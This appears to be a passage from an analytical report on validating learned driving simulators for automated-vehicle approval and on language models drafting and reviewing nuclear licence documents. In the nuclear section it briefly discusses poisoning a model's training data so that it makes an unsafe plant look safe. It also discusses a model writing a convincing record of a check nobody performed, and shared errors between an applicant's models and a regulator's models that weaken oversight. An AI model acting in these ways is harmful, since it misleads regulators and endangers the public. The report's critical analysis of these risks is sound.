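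A manufacturer could use such a model sooner to decide what to test. The MODEL-SI team ran its simulated flights through a program that groups similar results. The program picked out strong gusts of particular lengths, which engineers would have expected, and one value of the drone's mass at which structural loads rose, probably because of a resonance. The closing presentation suggests directing flight tests to conditions where safety margins are small or the model is uncertain. If the model picked a harmless condition, the manufacturer would waste a flight. The model could also miss a dangerous condition, so the manufacturer would still have to fly the tests it would have flown without the model.

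## Learned driving simulators as judges of automated vehicles

Some developers of automated vehicles now use learned models for a much larger task than predicting a propeller force, which engineers can compare with a measurement. They use a world model, a network trained on recorded driving, to generate video of a street in which a driving program controls the car, and judge the program by what happens in the video. In July 2026 a team at the Technical University of Munich proposed a list of evidence that should be required before a world model's results count.

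### How a world model reaches a verdict

Developers train the model on camera recordings together with a record of how the car moved. The model learns to predict the next images from the latest ones and a chosen action. A test then runs as a loop:

1. The driving program receives images of a street and chooses an action, such as gentle braking.
2. The world model generates the next images, in which the car has slowed a little and other road users have moved.
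3. The program responds to the new images, and the loop repeats for several seconds.
4. The developer, or another program, checks whether the car hit anything or left its lane.

In a closed-loop test, each action the driving program takes changes the images it receives next. Replaying a recording cannot do this, so if the program brakes earlier than the human driver did, the recorded images no longer match the car's position.

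*Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* (Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues, 2026) contrasts world models with engineered simulators, which run the same loop using parts that people designed separately. Engineers can check an engineered simulator's brake model against measured stopping distances and its camera model against real images, but a world model has no separate brake model to check. Some other learned simulators rebuild a single recorded scene in three dimensions, so developers can at least compare the result with the recording.

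A developer can measure part of the gap between a generative world model and reality by having the model continue a recording it has not seen, or by driving a real car through a manoeuvre the model has simulated. The Munich team's own proposal depends on such comparisons. The team calls the gap "immeasurable" because the model invents futures that nobody recorded, which is too strong, although nobody can check every future the model might generate.

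### European and UN rules for virtual tests

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* governs the approval of fully automated vehicles and devotes part of an annex to the credibility of virtual tests. The manufacturer writes a "simulation handbook" that states the tool's purpose, assumptions and limits. The manufacturer also documents code verification, estimates numerical errors, identifies the inputs that most affect the results and compares the tool with the real world. It must carry the uncertainties through to the final result and add safety margins where needed. The amount of checking depends on how badly an error could hurt someone and how much the simulated results influence the driving system. The FDA uses much the same two factors for device models.

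The regulation sets no numerical tolerances for comparing the simulation with reality. The manufacturer chooses and justifies the measures and thresholds. The approval authority must assess the documents and "may" run physical tests of the complete simulation.

These requirements apply to "any simulation model or virtual toolchain", so they do not exclude a world model. Some would be easy to meet. For example, a model that uses random numbers must be able to repeat a run exactly, which a developer can arrange by storing the numbers. But the manufacturer must also choose enough validation scenarios to ensure that the tool will "perform in the same manner" in other scenarios. The laws of motion help justify that claim for a brake model, but there is little to support it for a world model beyond the model's past results.

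The United Nations has prepared similar rules for a wider group of countries. A UN forum approved them in June 2026. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that virtual test tools must meet "strict credibility criteria" and that the rules were expected to take effect in about a month. However, a formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives governments six months to object to the binding version, Regulation 185. It will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object.

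According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems : Proposal for a new UN Regulation* (2026), the co-chair of the drafting group said the rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and monitoring of vehicles in service than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. Manufacturers must also explain any discrepancies between simulated and real results, according to *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement*, an article by the simulation company rFpro. A May 2026 workshop on extending virtual testing to other vehicle rules listed uncertainties, safety margins and credibility levels among the points that still needed agreement (GlobalAutoRegs' *Introduction of Virtual Testing*, 2026). A UN working group has until January 2029 to propose amendments to the rules for automated vehicles.

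### Credible parts and credible assemblies

In June 2026, engineers from the French research institute IRT SystemX, the carmakers Renault and Stellantis, and two other companies criticised this kind of assessment. *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (Barbedienne, Lanugue et al., 2026) compares five frameworks, including the European regulation and one from IRT SystemX itself. The engineers call such approaches "largely declarative" because they rely on what developers and suppliers report about their own models and give others few ways to verify it.

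That complaint seems aimed mainly at the two industry frameworks. The engineers describe the European regulation as "general and qualitative". But the complaint also partly applies to the regulation, because an authority can approve a vehicle without running its own test of the simulation. A March 2026 amendment, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), requires manufacturers to make safety management arrangements with their suppliers but does not change the credibility requirements.

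Their second objection is that all five frameworks assess models one at a time, although manufacturers connect many models, often from different suppliers, and small errors can add up. In an invented example, a simulated car travelling at 50 km/h stops 3 metres short of a pedestrian. The camera model detects the pedestrian 0.2 seconds too early, which shortens the simulated stopping distance by 2.8 metres. The brake model slows the car at 8 metres per second squared when the real brakes manage 7.5, which shortens it by another 0.8 metres. The real car would still stop in time if only one model were wrong, but with both errors it would need 3.6 metres more than the simulated car and would hit the pedestrian.

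The objection is slightly overstated for the European regulation, which requires manufacturers to propagate uncertainties through the whole chain of models. The regulation also lists validation of the integrated system as one of four options, but a manufacturer may choose "one or more" of them, and the other three cover only parts of the system.

A world model replaces the camera model, the brake model and the simulated traffic with one network, so developers don't have to worry about how different suppliers' models connect. But they can test the network only as a whole. If the generated car stops too soon, they can't easily tell whether the error is in how the network models the brakes, the road surface or the distance.

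### Actions missing from the recordings

World models learn mostly from recordings of human driving, and people rarely keep going when a pedestrian steps out in front of them. If a faulty driving program does keep going, the world model has to predict the result of an action that is rare in its training data. Oefinger and colleagues call this the action-coverage gap. In nearly all the recordings of such encounters, the car slows and the pedestrian gets across, so the model may generate that outcome even when the program does not brake.

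An ordinary accuracy test would hardly reveal that a model predicts poorly in the rare cases where drivers don't brake. Suppose drivers braked in all but 10 of 10,000 recordings, and the model predicts the outcome correctly in 99% of the cases with braking but only 50% of those without. Its overall accuracy would still be about 99%.

| Who is driving | Share of cases without braking | Correct predictions |
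|---|---|---|
| People, as in the recordings | 0.1% | 99.0% |
| A faulty driving program | 20% | 89% |

The model is least reliable when it tests the worst programs, and it would make a wrong prediction for half of this program's failures to brake. An engineered simulator is less prone to this problem because it calculates a collision from the positions of the car and the pedestrian, however unusual the driving. The MODEL-SI team could fill a similar gap in its propeller data by running new simulations, but a developer of a world model would have to record people or machines driving badly, presumably on a closed track.

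### The five levels

The Munich proposal adapts existing practice for accrediting simulators and limiting the conditions in which an automated vehicle may operate. It has five levels, and a model must satisfy each one before it can qualify for the next.

| Level | Evidence required | Status of the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| L0: Generation quality | The video looks realistic and stays stable over time | No support for a safety claim |
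| L1: Action-robust | Different commands lead to correspondingly different events | Still none, because the response may be physically wrong |
| L2: Envelope-declared | The developer states the conditions and length of time for which responses match reality, and the model refuses other cases | Valid only within those limits |
| L3: Failure-attributable | A method, calibrated on real failures, separates the simulator's mistakes from the driving program's | Failures outside the limits can be explained, but verdicts there still do not count |
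| L4: Verdict-transfer-validated | Outcomes in simulation correlate with real outcomes within the limits | Counts as safety evidence within the limits |

The "envelope" in L2 is the model's application domain. Designers can write this domain down in advance for an engineered simulator, but a world model's domain depends on what its training recordings happened to contain.

L4 is the right place to require real outcomes, but a correlation between simulated and real results is too weak a test for a regulator. Suppose three driving programs crash in 2, 4 and 6 of every 1,000 real test scenarios, and in 1, 2 and 3 of every 1,000 simulated ones. The correlation is perfect, but the simulated crash rates are half the real ones. Such a simulator is good enough for choosing the best program but not for deciding whether that program is safe enough. The team's example of L4 evidence comes from robots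 handling objects, where a learned simulator ranked control programs in roughly the right order. For vehicles, a regulator should also check how closely the simulated crash rates match the real ones.

Oefinger and colleagues present the levels as an initial proposal, not a mandatory standard. Nobody has yet tested whether the five levels are sufficient or in the right order, and the failure data needed for L3 are scarce.

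### Making the model refuse

At L2 the model must recognise cases unlike its training data, a task called out-of-distribution detection. One method is to train several world models and refuse a case when their predictions differ widely, although models trained on the same recordings may make the same mistakes.

Conformal prediction offers a more exact rule. The developer keeps 999 recorded cases out of training and scores how unusual each one is, such as by its distance from the most similar training example. The developer sets the threshold at the 950th lowest score, and the model gives no verdict on cases that score above it. If a new case comes from the same source as the other 999, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 5% chance of being above the threshold.

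This guarantee limits how often the model refuses an ordinary case, but not how often it accepts a strange one, which is the more dangerous mistake. How often it makes that mistake depends on the score. If the score is based only on the images, an ordinary street will pass even when the driving program does something extraordinary there, so the score must also take the action into account.

The same calculation can put a limit on prediction errors. If the 950th smallest error among the 999 cases is 1.2 metres, the next error has a 95% chance of being no larger. Both results assume exchangeability, which means that shuffling the old and new cases would not change their probabilities. A driving program that chooses different actions from human drivers breaks this assumption. Feeding the model's generated images back in as its next input also breaks it, because errors can build up. The 95% is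 also an average over all cases. If near-collisions make up 2% of them, errors could exceed the limit in every near-collision and the limit could still hold 95% of the time.

Refusals also have to count against the driving program until someone resolves them. EMA handles missing predictions for drug impurities in a similar way. Suppose a program passes 900 of 1,000 simulated scenarios and crashes in 20, and the world model refuses the other 80. Leaving out the refusals gives a crash rate of 2.2%, but the true rate could be as high as 10%. To resolve the refusals, the manufacturer could run those 80 scenarios on a track or in an engineered simulator.

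None of this is ready for practical use yet. Oefinger and colleagues report that no general procedure exists for defining a world model's training envelope and reliably detecting cases outside it.

### Vista and Epona

The Munich team measured the lower levels on two openly available driving models, Vista from 2024 and Epona from 2025. It scored 400 clips generated by each model, 50 for each of eight commanded manoeuvres, including curves, driving at constant speed, and starting and stopping.

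For L0, the team used scores that compare the overall statistics of generated and real clips. These scores don't measure whether a clip follows its command. For L1, the team used a separate neural network to estimate the car's manoeuvre and path from each clip, then compared these estimates with the command.

| Measure | Vista | Epona |
|---|---|---|
| Difference from real video, standard score (lower is better) | 151.3 | 159.4 |
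| Difference from real video, score more sensitive to motion (lower is better) | 51.6 | 86.1 |
| Difference from real driving paths (lower is better) | 2.72 | 2.59 |
| Clips showing the commanded manoeuvre | 33% | 54% |
| Average distance from the commanded path | 4.56 m | 2.35 m |
| Clips ending within 3 m of the commanded endpoint | 8% | 28% |
| Longest time with an average distance of 1.8 m or less | 1.6 s | 3.2 s |

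Vista's video was more realistic on both visual scores, but Epona followed commands better on every measure. Both produced the right manoeuvre more often than the 12.5% of clips expected by chance, so both passed L1. A developer who chose a test judge by picture quality would have picked the simulator that responded less accurately to the car's actions.

The last row gives the team's measure of how long a test can run before the error, averaged over the whole period, reaches 1.8 metres, half the width of an American traffic lane. From 50 km/h, a car that takes one second to react and then brakes at 8 metres per second squared needs about 2.7 seconds to stop. Vista's time is too short for that test, and Epona's is barely long enough. Even these times are generous, because an error that grows steadily is about twice its average by the end. Both models also responded poorly to commands to start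 or stop, and an emergency braking test requires the car to stop.

The comparison has some weaknesses. The network that estimated the paths was off by an average of 0.77 metres on real video, and its errors on generated video could be larger. The team scored Vista on clips that others had already released but generated Epona's clips itself, after converting the commands to a different format. As a check, the team reproduced Vista's published score for following commands. The gaps between the two models on L1 are probably too large for these problems to explain.

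The comparison of Vista and Epona shows that realistic video does not guarantee accurate responses. Two models are too few to estimate how often realism and accuracy diverge, and because these two differ in design, training data and size, the comparison cannot identify what caused the divergence here.

The experiment also did not use either model to judge a driving program. The team compared the generated paths with the commands, not with a real car's motion, so a model that generated a physically impossible turn on command would have scored well. The team also did not test whether either model could refuse unfamiliar cases. Neither model has therefore reached L2, and the results do not show whether a program that passes in Vista or Epona would be safe on a road.

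Track tests could supply some of the missing comparisons. The European regulation lists scenarios for testing the vehicle itself, including a dummy pedestrian crossing at 5 km/h and a car ahead braking hard. A developer could generate the same scenarios with the world model before the track results are known, making the comparison blind. If test drivers also braked late or not at all in front of soft dummies, the results would include some of the actions missing from ordinary recordings.

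## AI-written documents in nuclear licensing

An applicant for a reactor licence has to explain in writing, often over thousands of pages, why the plant would be safe. Companies and government laboratories now use language models to draft parts of these documents, and NRC staff use them to help review applications. The drafting models write the argument that connects technical predictions, such as a reactor's boiling limit, to the claim of safety. A laboratory can measure the boiling limit to check the prediction, but no single measurement can show whether the argument has left something out.

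### A licence chapter in one day

In March 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) announced that an AI tool called Gordian had written a 208-page document equivalent to part of an NRC licence application. Gordian took one day, and the department says a team would typically need four to six weeks. The company Everstar built the tool on Microsoft's Azure cloud service. The Idaho and Argonne national laboratories also took part.

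A commercial version of a demonstration reactor needs an NRC licence, which requires different documents from the department's own authorisation. Gordian converted a preliminary safety analysis of a generic gas-cooled reactor into a chapter for the NRC. Companies may soon need many such conversions. *NRC Finalizes Rule Allowing Reactor Applicants to Use DOE, DOW Demonstration Data* (Patel, 2026) describes the October rule that lets commercial applicants reuse this kind of material.

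Nuclear News' *The DOE’s plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026) gives the fullest account of the method. Gordian had the reactor's own safety analysis and two other expert-written documents, a safety analysis of the whole Idaho site and one for a facility that tests very small reactors. It could also search federal regulations and ADAMS, the NRC's document library. Gordian uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program finds relevant passages and the language model writes from them, citing each one. In written instructions for each step, experts told the model to state only what it could cite and to check its own work.

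One expert then reviewed the chapter and called it "consistent with what would be expected of a Revision 0 document", meaning a first draft. The department's announcement was more favorable, praising the output's "quality, rigor, and depth". The tool did not always distinguish a parameter's safety limit from its normal operating range. The chapter was also incomplete, which a department spokesperson attributed to the source documents being preliminary. Gordian flagged missing and inconsistent information in those documents, and the spokesperson called this an advantage over human reviewers, who might miss such problems through several rounds of review.

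The demonstration shows that a language model can produce a usable first draft very quickly. It is weaker evidence about accuracy, because there was only one reviewer and neither account gives the number of errors. Without an independent list of the gaps, nobody could know whether Gordian identified them "comprehensively", as the announcement says. The one-day figure covers only the writing, not the time experts spent preparing the instructions and checking the result.

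The team plans to address some of these weaknesses by adding a second AI agent to compare drafts with NRC guidance and a scoring scheme to grade confidence in Gordian's output. The department also wants a tool for recording and resolving discrepancies and a formal NRC working group on AI-assisted licensing. A later pilot would use approved safety analyses from willing companies. It would need a more secure computer system than the first test, which used only openly available documents.

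### Errors that a citation check can miss

Citations make some errors easy to catch. If the draft gives 815°C and the cited page gives 851°C, anyone who opens the page will see the mistake. But checking every statement by hand is slow, and checking a sample can miss many errors. If an expert checks 100 of the chapter's 2,000 factual statements at random and finds no errors, the expert can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 60 of the 2,000 are wrong. Software could compare every number with its source, so mismatched numbers should become rare.

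Confusing a safety limit with an operating range is harder to catch. Suppose a reactor's coolant normally stays below 750°C and its safety limit is 850°C. A draft that gives 850°C as the top of the normal range cites a real number from the right page. But if engineers started their accident calculations from 750°C, the draft would let operators run the plant up to 100°C hotter than the engineers had assumed.

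Checking a draft's citations may not reveal a mistake in its reasoning. Suppose each of two backup pumps fails once in 1,000 attempts to start it. The draft multiplies the two figures and states that both will fail once in a million attempts. But both pumps draw power from the same electrical panel, which fails once in 10,000 attempts. The true chance of losing both is about 100 times the stated figure, even though every number in the draft has a correct source.

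| Error in the draft | What a reviewer has to do to find it |
|---|---|
| Wrong or invented number | Open the cited page |
| Right number in the wrong role | Read the source and understand how the plant operates |
| Wrong inference from correct facts | Work through the argument |
| Hazard left out | Look for hazards independently, since there is no statement to check |

Retrieval helps mainly with the kind of error in the first row. Human authors also make all four kinds, so a fair test would count errors in comparable documents written by people and by AI.

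A literature review by NASA researchers Mallory Graydon and Sarah Lehman found no studies that compared the costs of different ways of writing or assessing safety arguments, and none that measured how automation affects the people who supervise it. Guerra and Khlaaf (2025) cite the review in *Fission for Algorithms*, a report from the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry.

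*Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination* (2026) tests models on the exam for people who run reactors. The exam is easy to score because it has agreed answers, but finding a hazard missing from a 208-page argument is a different skill. Boring, Spielman and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence Nuclear Evaluation (GAINE)*, note that the evaluation of language models still lacks common standards. Their framework, from Idaho National Laboratory, sorts evaluations into 12 categories, from checking the training data to monitoring a system in use. Each category has an automated and a human version. The framework helps a developer choose which kinds of test to run, but it does not set a pass mark or an acceptable error rate.

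### The dispute over drafting

Supporters argue that much licensing work is clerical. Moving an existing analysis into another agency's format takes weeks of an engineer's time and adds nothing to the plant's safety. If AI does the drafting, experts can spend that time on review. The Department of Energy cites a study by its reactor innovation centre, which found that AI could cut drafting time and review cycles by as much as half. The NRC's 18-month deadline for new reactors has increased the pressure to save time. Axios' *AI-nuclear partnership aims to streamline licensing* (2025) describes one plan made under that pressure, by a national laboratory and the company Atomic Canyon, to combine detailed simulations with AI that automates parts of the review.

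Guerra and Khlaaf reply that producing documents is not the main purpose of licensing. The people responsible for a plant are supposed to understand and control its risks, and they gain much of that understanding by working out the safety argument themselves. A company that hands this work to a language model could end up with a good document that its engineers cannot defend. Guerra and Khlaaf also expect reviewers to trust fluent text too readily, a tendency called automation bias. They argue that reviewing carefully enough to overcome this bias might take longer than writing the document without AI.

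Their figures on accuracy are less persuasive. They cite a test in which leading models of 2024 answered fewer than half of a set of short factual questions correctly, and a medical test in which small changes of wording cut accuracy by up to 38%. Models have improved greatly since then. The designers of the factual test also selected questions that an earlier model got wrong, and they made the models answer from memory, whereas Gordian writes from documents it is given. Comparing these scores with the 95 to 99% reliability expected of nuclear safety systems is misleading too, because a draft goes through several reviews before anyone relies on it.

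The argument about understanding does not depend on how accurate the models are. It applies only weakly to Gordian's conversion, because experts had already analysed the reactor and written the source documents. It would be much stronger if a company asked a model to identify the hazards of a new design. A regulator could test whether the applicant's engineers understand the safety argument by questioning them without the document in front of them.

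Critics also worry that someone could tamper with a model's training data and cause it to write documents that make an unsafe plant look safe, or that a model with access to sensitive designs could leak them. Guerra and Khlaaf point out that the AI companies promoting faster licensing want the electricity for their data centres. This is a reason to examine the companies' claims closely, though it doesn't make them false.

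### AI in the NRC's own reviews

NRC staff have had a chatbot, SimplifAI, since August 2025. It uses an OpenAI model and answers from NRC documents instead of the web, according to FedScoop's *NRC uses more AI than its inventory suggests* (2026). MeriTalk reports that staff can use it with nonpublic information because it runs inside the agency's computer environment. They may also use public AI tools, but not with nonpublic information.

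The NRC has adapted SimplifAI for power uprates, in which the owner of an existing reactor asks to run it at higher power. Each review covers about 120 technical areas and involves 17 branches of the agency, which wants to finish the review in under 12 months. Nakanishi's *Use of Artificial Intelligence for Power Uprate Reviews* describes two versions of the tool, called companions, each with a chosen set of documents and prepared prompts.

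Project managers use one companion for routine tasks, such as summarising an application on one page or checking that it contains the required elements. This companion can also sort each technical section into one of three bins, using the agency's criteria for how closely to review it, and explain each choice. The NRC is developing the other companion with reactor and containment specialists. It compares an application with earlier ones, checks it against reviewers' past questions, and provides templates for the evaluation.

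A sorting mistake could do more harm than a poor summary. A reviewer who reads the application will probably notice a wrong summary, but if the companion puts a difficult section in too light a bin, nobody may read it closely enough to notice. The NRC requires a person to remain in charge. For sorting, that person needs to read a sample of the sections in the lightest bin as well as the companion's reasons for putting them there.

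Comparing an application with past questions can find only the kinds of problem that reviewers have raised before. Kaizer criticized assessment frameworks that rely on experience for the same reason. This weakness matters less for the uprate of a familiar reactor than for a new design.

### The claim of faster reviews

In June 2026 the NRC's chief data officer, Basia Sall, said that AI was shortening reviews (Graham, 2026, *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says*). The claim is plausible because searching decades of records by hand is slow. But the NRC changed several other things at about the same time, so shorter reviews are weak evidence that AI was the cause.

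In May 2025 an executive order directed the agency to set deadlines of no more than 12 or 18 months for its decisions, including those on power uprates. According to the NRC's *Licensing Efficiencies*, revised milestones took effect on 23 May 2025, almost three months before SimplifAI existed. The agency also shortened individual schedules, cutting six months from its review of TerraPower's Kemmerer reactor in Wyoming. The NRC says it limited reviews by its independent advisory committee to new and noteworthy issues. Sall told FedScoop in March that most of the agency's uses of AI were still pilots, and Nakanishi's presentation on power uprates lists lessons learned but no measured savings.

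The NRC could isolate the effect of AI by recording staff hours for the same task with and without SimplifAI, on applications of similar difficulty. It would also need to check whether the faster reviews were as good, for example by counting the errors that staff find after finishing a review.

Sall told MeriTalk that demand for electricity from AI data centres was adding to the pressure on the NRC to process applications faster, and that using AI was one way to do this "without sacrificing rigor". NRC slides on the agency's plans for 2026 include testing AI agents and using AI in acceptance reviews, which determine whether an application is complete enough to examine.

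### Similar models on both sides

If an applicant drafts a document with one model and the NRC reviews it with the same model or a closely related one, the review may miss the draft's errors. Their tools already have much in common. SimplifAI and Gordian both run on Azure and draw on the NRC's records, although the Department of Energy's announcement does not name Gordian's underlying model. World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* (2026) describes an industry tool whose search models were trained on more than 53 million pages of NRC data. An applicant could use such a tool to make sure that a draft answers every question the NRC has asked before. The draft would then easily pass a comparison with past questions, whether or not the plant was any safer.

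The programs that predict mutagenic impurities showed how much shared errors can weaken a second check. In nuclear licensing, the applicant and the NRC could measure this effect by planting known errors in a document. Suppose they plant 40 reasoning errors, and the applicant's checking model and the NRC's model each miss 10. If the misses were independent, both models would miss only two or three of the same errors. If they miss eight of the same errors, the NRC's model catches only two of the 10 that the applicant's model missed. Using models from different companies might help, but models trained on similar text can still miss the same errors.

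All these plans rely on people as the main safeguard, but people may be less alert when two AI systems agree. The pathologists who used AIM-NASH agreed closely with one another, largely because they had accepted the same machine score. An NRC engineer could avoid some of this influence by writing down the main safety concerns before seeing the AI's assessment.

In *Overcoming the Regulatory Bottleneck via Agent-to-Agent Protocols*, Dave, Grabaskas and colleagues (2026) propose connecting the applicant's and regulator's AI agents directly. They argue that most of the cost of licensing comes from formal exchanges between organisations, not from writing. NuScale spent over $500 million on the application for its small reactor design and received about 4,000 requests for additional information. Each side's agent would keep its own data private and send messages in fixed formats. Whatever a side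 chose to disclose would go into a shared record that nobody could alter, and people would make the decisions that matter for safety.

| | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated present process | 42 months | $89 million |
| Separate AI agents on each side | 21 months | $54–74 million |
| Agents connected by the protocol | 15 months | $21–44 million |

The savings reported in *AI Application for Accelerating NRC Licensing Reviews* (Dave, 2026) are projections based on a pilot and an analysis of 1,236 NRC documents, and they depend heavily on the comparison. The paper's estimate of $28 million is 94% lower than NuScale's $500 million, but only 69% lower than the $89 million also given in the paper.

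Dave also reports that 95% of the exchanges between applicants and the NRC involved no issue that blocked the review. This is the best argument for automating them. But if NuScale's 4,000 requests followed the same pattern, about 200 involved a blocking issue, and the agents would have to recognise those and pass them to people. If the agents missed one in ten of the 200, they would settle 20 blocking issues without an engineer.

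The shared record would make it easy to trace who sent a statement and when. A digital fingerprint on each document would reveal later tampering, but neither the record nor the fingerprint can show that the statement was true when the agent sent it.

### Duties that already apply

The NRC's rules make no exception for text written by software. Section 50.9 requires the information that an applicant provides to be "complete and accurate in all material respects". An invented number or an omission can break this rule. The applicant must also sign the application under oath or affirmation, so it cannot shift responsibility for a false statement to the software vendor. Section 50.34, which Guerra and Khlaaf cite, sets out what the safety analysis must contain.

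The quality assurance rules in Appendix B to the same part of the regulations cover work that affects a plant's safety functions. An applicant may give some of this work to contractors but remains responsible for it. The rules also require that "individuals or groups" other than those who produced the design check it. The rules do not mention AI. If one AI agent produced the design and another checked it, the applicant would have a weak argument that it had met this requirement, especially if both agents used the same model.

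To meet these duties, the applicant would need to know how each passage was produced. It could record the model version and keep the instructions, the source documents and the reviewer's corrections. The Department of Energy also hopes to extend Gordian's methods to quality assurance documents. These need particular care because a language model can write a convincing record of a check that nobody carried out.

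The duties establish who is responsible but don't specify how much checking is enough. A careful applicant and a careless one could both sign the same statement, and the NRC might not discover the difference until someone found an error.

### The search for guidance

The NRC began examining in June 2023 whether its rules could cope with AI. The resulting report, published in October 2024, covered the regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides. The NRC summarises its conclusion as a framework that is "generally sufficient", with some areas that need clarification. (The agency's website now calls the technology "super intelligence", or SI. NRC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that an executive order of September 2026 changed the term and that it refers to the same systems.)

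In its report, the Southwest Research Institute identified 71 guides with possible gaps, in eight categories. One category is "special computations", which could include a learned prediction of the boiling limit. Others concern AI used in the plant, for example where rules assume that a person will take an action. No category is specifically about AI that drafts applications. The institute recommended new guidance on data quality, testing for rare events, fail-safe design, and how predictions are tested and documented.

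A staff working group then considered what to do, and Dennis (2025) presented its views that September in *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group*. The group preferred several kinds of written guidance, from an internal desk guide to a general regulatory guide on AI, and suggested starting with the uses most likely to arrive soon. Its least preferred options included a new regulation, reliance on industry standards and no change at all. The group observed that applicants and reviewers both find it difficult to judge whether a submission is complete without guidance.

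This is consistent with the 2024 report, because a general rule such as section 50.9 can apply to AI even when nobody knows what evidence would satisfy it. Makers of medical devices face the same difficulty with learned models. The working group's response for now is also similar. It encourages applicants to meet the agency early and share drafts.

International work has mostly concerned AI that helps run a plant. In September 2024 the American, British and Canadian regulators jointly published principles for developing AI systems for nuclear use. The NRC describes them as guiding principles for keeping facilities safe and secure, so they are more general than the guidance the working group had in mind. The NRC is now working with French and German organisations on a more practical framework for software that analyses text, with case studies from each country. The American case study uses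 AI to classify and analyse reports of events at nuclear plants.

The OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency tried a different approach, a rehearsal called RegLab. In two workshops, regulators, plant operators and technology developers from several countries examined a mock case for an imaginary AI system that looks for anomalies in a plant's live data. The case covered safety, security, safeguards against the misuse of nuclear material, and environmental protection. Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026) reports that the participants saw benefits, including earlier detection of faults, but found it hard to justify the system technically. They wanted independent checks of its data and tight limits to keep it within the conditions it was trained on.

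The participants also concluded that an AI system's ability to explain its output is not enough when the consequences are serious. They suggested checking the output against fixed rules or a physics model. The same could be done for a drafted licence chapter. Engineers who recalculated the failure rate of the two pumps from the plant's wiring diagram would find the shared electrical panel, whereas a second language model given the same draft might leave the original figure uncorrected.
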